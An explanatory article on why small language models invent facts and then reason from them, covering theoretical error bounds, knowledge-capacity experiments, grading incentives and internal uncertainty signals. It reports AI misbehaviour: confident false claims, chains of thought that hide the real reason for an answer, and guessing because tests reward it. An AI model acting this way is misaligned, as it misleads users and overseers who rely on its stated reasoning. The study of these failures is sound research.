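# How small language models invent facts and then reason from them

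## What the failure is and how a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Language models sometimes state facts that have no basis, which researchers call hallucination. When a model works through a question in several steps, it can invent a fact early on and then treat it as established in later steps. The final answer then looks carefully derived even though it depends on an invented fact. Models of every size do this, but small ones deserve separate attention because people run them on phones and laptops, sometimes without a network connection for looking things up.

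Suppose someone asks a small model for the founding year of the university that the botanist Ada Merrow attended. Merrow does not exist, but the model writes: "She studied at Uppsala University. Uppsala was founded in 1477. The answer is 1477."

The model invented the first sentence, which says where she studied. The second sentence is true, and the answer follows logically from both, so a reader who checks the date or the reasoning will find no error. The only false claim is also the hardest part to check, because there is no record of her to contradict it.

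An invented fact is a specific factual claim that the model states without support in its input or training data, and that is false or baseless. A premise is a statement that later steps assume to be true. Adoption is the use of an invented or false statement as a premise. It happens here in the last sentence, where the model gives the founding date of Uppsala as the answer to a question about Ada Merrow.

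### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers derive the set of possible tokens, the vocabulary, from a body of text before training and then fix it for good, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. Given any sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this quantity as

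Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The context is everything the model has in front of it at that moment: the user's question plus whatever the model has already written in reply.

The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

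In the made-up example of the botanist Merrow, the reply at one point reads "She studied at". Suppose the model now gives "Uppsala" a probability of 6 percent, "Cambridge" 5 percent and "Edinburgh" 4 percent, and spreads the rest over a long list of other names. The words "She studied at" are normally followed by an institution, so an admission of ignorance gets hardly any probability and the model will produce some name. Once "Uppsala" is in the context, the model predicts the next token from a text that includes it, and nothing in that text shows whether the name came from something the model had learned or from a random draw among unlikely candidates.

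Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, rather than from this word-by-word procedure. They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over next words. If they are right, the procedure matters more for what happens after the invention, because each piece of output becomes part of the next input.

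The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers fit the parameters to a very large body of text until the model's predictions come close to how such text continues. This produces a base model, which continues a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training refines the base model, often through instruction tuning, in which developers train it further on requests paired with good responses so that it replies like an assistant. The same parameters hold what the model has learned about Uppsala and about how botanists' biographies usually read, and neither stage builds a separate table of facts for the model to consult.

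A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how users can prompt one by showing the model worked examples or by adding "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models need neither, because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before answering. Apart from a few experimental designs, the survey finds no obvious structural difference between these models and ordinary chat models, so the points above about tokens and context apply to both.

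Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because later steps can use the earlier results from the context. In one of the survey's examples, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. A model that first writes "8 golf balls" only has to halve 8 in the next step. If the model invents a university, later steps use it in the same way.

### What counts as a small model

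People measure a model's size by its number of parameters but disagree on the upper limit for a "small" one. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building small models into a mobile app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion but lists a model of 3.8 billion among its examples. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) sets the limit at 12 billion but allows up to about 20 billion. People still ordinarily call a small model a "large language model" because, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* remarks, *large* is part of a fixed term.

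The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough there to serve one user. It adds that most models below 10 billion parameters met this test in 2025. A workable convention is therefore to call a language model small if it has roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer. This includes both the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

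Small models are attractive mostly because they use fewer resources and give their users more control. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one of 70 to 175 billion, and adapting the small one to a new task takes only a few hours on a graphics processor. *lm-Meter* (2025) stresses privacy, since patient records or company documents never leave the device if the model runs on it.

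People who use a small model give up some raw ability, but *Less Is More* argues that small models also fail in different ways. When a program asks a large cloud model for data in JSON, a standard structured format, the reply is almost always valid JSON. A small model may break the format, or it may return valid JSON with wrong values in it. The Merrow answer is similar to the second case, since its form is correct but its content is wrong.

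### What "hallucination" means

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning more than once. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world. Kalai and colleagues use it in roughly this last sense, for plausible falsehoods.

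*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, proposes a narrower definition of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. For example, a model might describe the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, which would be an extrinsic hallucination. The paper treats factual errors as a separate category. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is consistent with the model's training data.

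"She studied at Uppsala University" is an extrinsic hallucination by this standard, but it might not be a hallucination under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose. They ask evaluators to state a reference for what is true and to mark each claim against it as true, false or unknown. Only false claims count as hallucinations, and if the reference has no entry for Ada Merrow, evaluators might mark the sentence "unknown". The definition of an invented fact covers the sentence because it includes claims that have no basis. It excludes the Tokyo answer, which had support in the training data, though a later step that relied on Tokyo would still adopt a false premise.

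### Failures that resemble it

If the model had written that Uppsala, founded in 1477, turned 449 in 2026, it would have made an arithmetic error. The correct figure is 549, which a reader can work out from the two dates in the sentence. In *ReasoningLens*, a tool for inspecting long chains of thought, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate knowledge errors, such as factual hallucinations, from logical errors and from formal errors, which include arithmetic. They inserted errors of known types into clean chains of thought and had five models, none of them small, look for them. All five did worse on knowledge errors than on formal ones. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100 on knowledge errors and 86.0 on formal errors, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

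*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise. The term fits the last Merrow sentence, "The answer is 1477", well, but the incorrect premise has a different origin. In a mathematical chain, it usually comes from a miscalculation or a bad inference, which a checker can find by redoing the step. In the Merrow example, it comes from an invented fact, and recalculating cannot reveal that Ada Merrow never went to Uppsala.

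In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a checker around this difference. In their example, a model has to say how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch took place in 1992 (the real year was 1990) and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The checker splits the chain into sentences and works out which statements serve as premises for which others. It then searches the web for evidence on each factual claim and passes each inference to a logic solver. The subtraction follows from its premise, so only the web search can catch the error. On the Merrow chain, the search would find nothing that says she studied elsewhere, so the claim would fail only because Chen and colleagues chose to flag claims for which the search finds no sources.

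A model can also go wrong by accepting a false premise from the user. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions that assumed them more or less strongly. Qwen3 8B, the only small model tested, failed to reject 33 percent of the false claims with its reasoning mode on and 45 percent with it off. This failure is not always easy to separate from invention. The Merrow question presupposes that she existed, and a more cautious model would have objected to that. But the model, not the user, supplied the premise about Uppsala, and it could have done the same for a real but obscure botanist, when the question would have contained no false assumption.

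The last problem that resembles this failure is a chain of thought that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong option, and looked at the cases where a model switched to that option. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 56.9 percent of those cases for OLMo-3-7B-Think and 60.9 percent for Nemotron-Nano-9B. A second grading method gave 80.2 and 67.4 percent, so the numbers depend heavily on the grader. Under both methods, small models sometimes print reasons other than the ones that led to their answers.

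This matters for the Merrow case because the text alone cannot prove that the answer depended on the sentence about Uppsala. Wang and colleagues describe the usual way to check, which is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Here, one could replace "Uppsala" with "Lund", a university founded in 1666, and let the model continue. If it now answers 1666, the answer depended on the name of the university, but if it still answers 1477, the written reasoning did not affect the answer.

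### Three conditions, multiplied

For an answer to rest on an invented fact, the model has to invent the fact, a later step has to use it, and the model has to let it stand. In terms of probability:

**P(answer rests on an invented fact) = P(invented) × P(used as a premise, given invented) × P(not withdrawn, given used)**

Each probability is conditional on what came before it, so the formula does not assume that the three events are independent. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a model invents a university for 40 percent of nonexistent botanists, builds on the invention in 80 percent of those cases, and fails to take it back in 90 percent of the cases where it has built on it. The product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29 percent. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the result. If the model took back half of the inventions it had built on, and the other two probabilities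 stayed the same, the result would fall to 16 percent.

The product describes one claim in one kind of question. Real values vary with the model and the task, so it is unsafe to multiply an invention rate from one experiment by a withdrawal rate from another. The product also leaves out any new false claims the model may make that are consistent with the first. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this hallucination snowballing. It doesn't happen in the Merrow answer, where the second sentence is true.

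Most of the available figures concern only P(invented). A test that grades the reply to a single short question can't measure anything else, because the reply ends before any later step could use the claim or take it back.

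## Why a small model states a false fact

The first factor in the product is P(invented). Kalai and colleagues give the best-developed explanation of it, arguing that a base model would state some falsehoods even if its training data contained none. Their main result holds for models of any size, so it alone doesn't explain why small models do worse.

### From judging statements to producing them

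Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with what seems an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They call this second task the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can be used for it, because the model assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. If those probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject, the model will produce false statements about that subject.

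To make this exact, they take all the plausible statements on a subject, such as people's birthdays, and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The judge then faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is a lower bound:

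**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more false answers than true ones. A birthday, for example, has one true date and 364 false ones. If the data contain no clue to the date, the judge does little better than random guessing, so its misclassification rate is close to one half and the model's error rate is close to 100 percent.

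The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the model to give high probability to text that occurs. If the accepted statements had too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, and training should find such a simple improvement.

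A badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to the rest. But neither fits the distribution of ordinary text, which is what pretraining trains a model to do. The result therefore covers base models, and post-training could in principle remove the errors.

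In the Merrow example, nothing in the training data makes "She studied at Uppsala University" more likely than the same sentence with "Lund" in place of "Uppsala", so the model spread its probability over several universities.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can get some facts right without having seen them because they follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does. Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from an estimator due to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species caught only once. Turing's estimator gives about a 20 percent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught.

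The same reasoning applies to training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

**error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a single question. Take a billion examples, 200 million of which appear once. Then s is 0.20, and the next two terms each come to about 0.005. The model will be wrong at least 19 percent of the time, less whatever δ allows.

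The facts that appear once are used to estimate the share of people who never appeared. The model may well get the facts right, and it could memorize them all and still fail on those people. Merrow is an extreme case of someone who never appeared. She does not quite fit the theory, in which every question has one correct answer, because the only valid response about her is abstention (saying "I don't know").

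This bound does not include the number of parameters, so it is the same for a model with a billion parameters and one with a trillion if they train on the same data. Size can matter through another of the paper's results, which replaces the misclassification rate with the best rate that any model of a given type could achieve. The paper's example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must be wrong at least half the time when it chooses between "her mind" and "his mind". A modern small model can use the whole sentence, but it has less room to store facts than a large one.

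### How many facts fit in a billion parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store. They generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and trained models from scratch on only these biographies. The models were variants of GPT-2 with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits it takes to record them. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits.

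When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

One biography takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, enough for 42 million biographies. This extrapolates somewhat from the experiment, whose largest model was half that size. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

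Later measurements gave different numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings of tokens and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The last column below applies each figure to the same imaginary biographies.

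| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Biographies per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appeared 1,000 times | 2 | 42 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appeared 100 times | 1 | 21 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appeared 1,000 times, with parameters later cut to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 76 million |
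| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 17 million |

The experiments measure slightly different things. Allen-Zhu and Li checked that their models could answer questions about the stored facts after some further training, which can't be done with random strings. The 0.8 is the most that particular models stored in particular runs, and the paper does not present it as a ceiling. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The third row matters for phones and laptops, where people often run models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Compression to 8 bits barely reduced capacity.

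Fifteen million biographies would cover a great many botanists, but real training data are much less tidy. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, only an eighth of the training text contained useful facts, and the rest was worthless. The model's capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, which would leave a billion-parameter model with room for about a million biographies. When every useful passage began with a marker, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. An obscure botanist may appear in only a handful of documents, far fewer than 100. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a review of theories of hallucination, notes that limited capacity can favor frequent knowledge over rare facts.

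Tests on real models show the same dependence on size. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. On the third level, models below a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest reached 97 percent.

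The same study compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier work cited in the study found that reasoning ability per parameter has been doubling about every three and a half months. A recent small model may therefore reason much better than its predecessor from a premise that is just as likely to be made up. The test scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so it would miss some of the newer models' factual knowledge if they give that answer more often.

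### Facts seen but stored badly

A model can get a fact wrong even though the fact was in its training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate this error from the error on facts that the model never saw. They imagine N questions with K possible answers each, and a model that has seen the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory. The correct answers are random, so the model cannot work them out, and it has to answer every question. Then

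**error rate ≥ (M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)**

where D(B/M) is the lowest error rate that any method of storage can achieve with B/M bits per fact. The first half of the sum covers facts that the model saw, and the second half covers facts that it did not see and has to guess.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the model has seen 600 of the answers. Storing one answer perfectly takes about 3.3 bits, so storing all 600 takes about 2,000. If the model has only 1,000 bits, D is about 0.26, so it gets at least 26 percent of the seen facts wrong. It has to guess the other 400 answers and gets 90 percent of them wrong. Its minimum overall error rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.9, or about 52 percent. Doubling the memory would lower this minimum to 36 percent, but adding more would not lower it further, because the remaining errors are on facts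 missing from the data.

Wang, Xu and Guo taught Qwen3-8B made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit, by training a small set of added parameters. When the number of added parameters was fixed, the model made more errors on these facts as the number of facts grew. With more added parameters, it could learn more facts before its errors increased.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a reason why a model that has lost a fact might state a false one instead of leaving it out. False statements can far outnumber true ones. If a botanist attended only one of 300 universities, there is one true statement about where they studied and 299 false ones. To accept only the true one, a model has to store enough information to tell it apart from all the others. The paper argues that when facts are this sparse among plausible statements, a model with limited memory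 will tend to accept many false statements as facts. On this account, a shortage of space directly causes a small model to assert falsehoods as well as forget facts.

### Missing facts or unreliable retrieval

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) argue that small models often hold the right fact but fail to retrieve it reliably. They reject missing knowledge as the main cause of false answers. Their evidence is that the same model gives both right and wrong answers when asked the same question many times.

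The researchers wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as "Who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020?", and asked each one about 2020 and about 2022. Ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered each of the 200 questions 150 times. Five of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters: DeepSeek 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Yi 1.5 9B and Gemma 2 9B. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labeled the 300,000 answers as correct, false or an admission of ignorance. One model sometimes answered the Nobel question correctly with the World Food Programme and sometimes incorrectly with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Al Gore.

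For each model, the researchers kept only questions with at least five correct and five false answers. On average across those questions and the ten models, 80.9 percent of answers were false. The figure ranged from 66.4 percent for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) to 87.6 percent for Mistral 7B. For the five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, it was between 81 and 88 percent.

Five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence that a model has learned a fact. A model that had learned nothing about the 2020 football season and picked at random from 20 famous clubs would name the right one seven or eight times on average. Luck is a much less likely explanation for questions with many possible answers, such as which novel won the Booker Prize. The filter therefore probably keeps some questions whose answers the model has learned and some that it answered correctly by luck, and it cannot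 separate the two.

The 80.9 percent also overstates how often the models got the main fact wrong. The prompt called for an extensive answer with added details, and a false detail could make the whole answer count as false. One model correctly named Justin Thomas as the winner of the 2022 PGA Championship but invented a wrong score and a title he had not won. People who checked 1,000 of Claude's labels disagreed with 121, and in 117 of those cases they accepted an answer that Claude had marked as false. The models also ran with 4 bits per parameter, which may have removed some of their knowledge, although the compression method differed from the one Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

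Ricco and colleagues also converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and found that correct answers usually lie closer together than false ones. This fits their view that correct answers share a stable core. But false answers would also be more scattered if they were guesses.

A better test would compare the model's correct answers with what guessing would produce. A model that names a club just as often for seasons the club did not win is probably guessing among famous clubs, but if it names the club much more often for the season the club won, it has stored something about that season.

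Asking for the fact in a different way also helps. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, except for one detail that ruled one of them out. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of large models from four companies, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the models had to reply with only a name. In many of these errors, the model had answered the separate questions correctly, so it had the facts but failed to use them. The experiment did not include small models, but the method would work on them.

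A model may have stored a fact even if it fails every question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model can memorize a biography word for word yet answer almost no questions about it if the training data always gave the biography in the same wording. The clearest evidence that a model lacks a fact comes from experiments like the one on Qwen3-8B, where the researchers know exactly which facts the model has seen.

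The same model can lack some facts and fail to retrieve others that it has stored. Bojie Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised factual accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and vanished on the most obscure ones. We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a model retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

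A false answer about a real but obscure botanist could be a case of failed retrieval, but one about Merrow cannot, because there is no fact about her to retrieve. Suppose the real botanist studied at Lund, and someone asks a small model 150 times where she studied. If it answers "Lund" 60 times and no other university more than 10 times, it has probably stored the fact, and it would answer correctly if it always picked its most probable answer. If it answers "Uppsala" nine times, "Cambridge" eight and "Lund" six, it has probably stored little beyond which universities botanists tend to attend. Both results would pass the filter that Ricco and colleagues used.

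### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

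Their remedy is to tell the model in the question itself that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

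Suppose the model's best guess for the real botanist is Uppsala, with a 6 percent chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing earns an average of 0.06 points and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better. With a threshold of 0.5, guessing loses an average of 0.88 points (0.06 − 0.94), so abstaining is better.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers train their models toward these tests and that models guess as a result. The mathematics does not prove this, since it shows only which answer earns the most points, but the claim is plausible because companies compete on published scores. If it is right, the effect should be greater in small models, because they lack the answer more often and so have more opportunities to guess.

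### When the model detects an unfamiliar name

A model may invent a university even when its internal activity indicates that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence of such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate directions, each active on only a few kinds of input. Some directions indicated whether the model recognized an entity, such as an athlete or a movie, as one it could recall facts about.

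Ferrando and colleagues found that these directions had a causal effect on whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, even though the autoencoders came from the base model. The researchers take this to mean that post-training repurposed an existing signal. The directions also disrupted attention heads (the components that move information from one place in the text to another), particularly those that normally carry an entity's attributes to the point where the model predicts the next token.

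A base model may detect that a name is unfamiliar without becoming much more likely to say it doesn't know the person. Given the unfamiliar name "Ada Merrow", it can still continue with "She studied at", because biographies often do, and an admission of ignorance is unlikely to follow those words. In a chat model, detecting an unfamiliar name may make a refusal more likely, but not by enough to change the reply.

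An informal experiment by a newcomer to the field suggests that something similar happens in chat models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experimenter asked the models an ordinary question about the freezing point of water and then asked about it on an invented planet, Xylon. At each layer, the experimenter converted the model's internal activity into word probabilities and added up those for words such as "unknown", "unsure" and "fictional". For the Xylon question, the total rose sharply in the middle layers but fell before the output, and the models answered confidently. To test for a causal link, the experimenter replaced the activity of selected attention heads with their activity on the ordinary question. This lowered the total by about 14 percent in a Llama model and 7 percent in a Qwen model.

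The result shows that an unfamiliar name can have an effect inside a very small model even when the model answers confidently. It does not establish the experimenter's conclusion that the models detect their uncertainty and later suppress it. The evidence comes from a handful of similar questions and a hand-picked list of words, and probabilities read from the middle of a model are hard to interpret because later layers normally change them a great deal.

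A model can also recognize a name without having stored a particular fact about its bearer. Bojie Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o, a large model, recognized Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, but made up the names of its challenges. A small model could do the same with a botanist who appeared a few times in its training data. Her name would be familiar enough to prevent a refusal, but the model might never have stored her university.

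## How a stated claim becomes a premise for what follows

A model that has written "She studied at Uppsala University" will usually carry on as if the sentence were true. P(used as a premise, given invented), the second factor in the product, measures how often it does so. This happens partly because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, and nothing in that procedure separates a fact the user supplied from a guess the model made two sentences earlier.

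### From many candidates to one sentence

The made-up figures below follow the Merrow answer from the guess to the conclusion, treating each name or year as one token.

| The text so far ends with | Most probable next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "She studied at" | Uppsala | 6% |
| "Uppsala was founded in" | 1477 | 97% |
| "The answer is" | 1477 | 98% |

Before the model names a university, the chance that its reply will end with the year 1477 is about 6 percent, plus a little for Tübingen, which was founded the same year. Once "Uppsala" is in the context, the chance is about 95 percent, even though the model has gained no information about Merrow.

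This can happen without random sampling. A program that always picked the most probable token would pick Uppsala at 6 percent, and the sentence would read the same as if the probability had been 96 percent. A person who was guessing might write "probably Uppsala", but a model does this only if training has made such words likely at that point, and often it hasn't. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models, four of them with 7 billion parameters or fewer, for hallucination in programming tasks. About two thirds of the hallucinations came with no hedge.

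A single token can settle a model's final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked how the likelihood of each final answer changed as GPT-3.5, a large model, wrote each new token. In many common test tasks, the likelihood of one answer jumped from low to high after a single token.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the uncertainty directly in small models. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti computed the entropy of the next-token distribution around the start of the first unsupported claim. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are about equally likely. For the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy rose from the equivalent of about 1.8 equally likely tokens to 4, then settled at 1.9. For the 0.6-billion-parameter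 model, it rose from 2.7 to 15, then settled at 4.3. In all four models, half of the rise disappeared in less than one token.

The start of any new claim is harder to predict than its middle, so part of the spike may not be caused by falsehood. The fall is more informative. A few words into a false claim, the larger models predicted the next word with almost as much confidence as before the claim began.

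### What the internal states still hold

Later steps can use more than the written words, because the model computes internal states (lists of numbers) for every token in the context, and later tokens can draw on them through attention. The model used its states at the end of "She studied at" to spread its probability over dozens of universities, so those states may still carry the information that no university stood out. But the states depend only on the text. They would be the same if a user had pasted the same words into the same place in the context, so they don't record that the model drew the university's name at random.

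Several studies have found that the internal states of reasoning models carry information about their later output. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) resampled the rest of the output after every reasoning step to see when the possible behaviors narrowed to one. The internal states at intermediate steps carried a good deal of information about how likely each behavior was. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that models commit internally to later output before it appears in the text, and looks for such early commitment in decisions to use a tool. A model might therefore have settled on a university before writing its name, though it is unlikely to have settled on one to which it gave a probability of 6 percent.

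Finding uncertainty in a model's internal states does not prove that later steps use it. To test that, researchers change the states and see whether the output changes. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) started from words that express doubt or certainty and found the corresponding directions in models' internal states, including one for missing information. When they pushed the states along such directions, the models' answers became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

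The most direct evidence comes from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They interrupted three reasoning models whenever one proposed an answer and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the average difference between the internal states at high and low ratings as a "confidence direction". Subtracting this direction right after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or a similar word by 36 to 42 percentage points, while adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points.

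So later steps can respond to a confidence signal inside the model, but it is less clear how much they do so when nobody interferes. In the same experiment, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and whether it stopped at that answer was only 0.15, where the highest possible value was 0.59. All three models had 32 billion parameters, and the confidence concerned a worked answer rather than a single recalled fact. To test a small model on the Merrow case, one could compare her with a well-known botanist who did study at Uppsala. If "She studied at Uppsala University" is followed by a hedge or a "Wait" more often for Merrow, the uncertainty is affecting later tokens. If there is no difference, either the model no longer represents the uncertainty or the later tokens don't depend on it.

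### False reasons for a wrong answer

The experiment that gave snowballing its name shows a model building on its own mistake. Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions and gave them to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveler could get from one city to another. The correct answer was always yes for the first set and no for the other two.

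GPT-3.5 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4 95.7 percent of the time. A justification followed every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model about the supporting claim alone. When asked whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

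In a new session, GPT-3.5 rejected 67 percent of its own false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues counted only these rejected claims as snowballed, since a false claim that the model accepts again may reflect incorrect knowledge. They concluded that the models made the snowballed claims to stay consistent with the "Yes" or "No" they had already given.

For the version they presented at a 2024 conference, Zhang and colleagues added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, and repeated the tests on newer releases of the OpenAI models.

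| Model | Wrong on flights | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | False support rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 82% | 68% | 31% | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 88% | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 97% | 50% | 53% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 97% | 95% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 99% | 53% | 93% |

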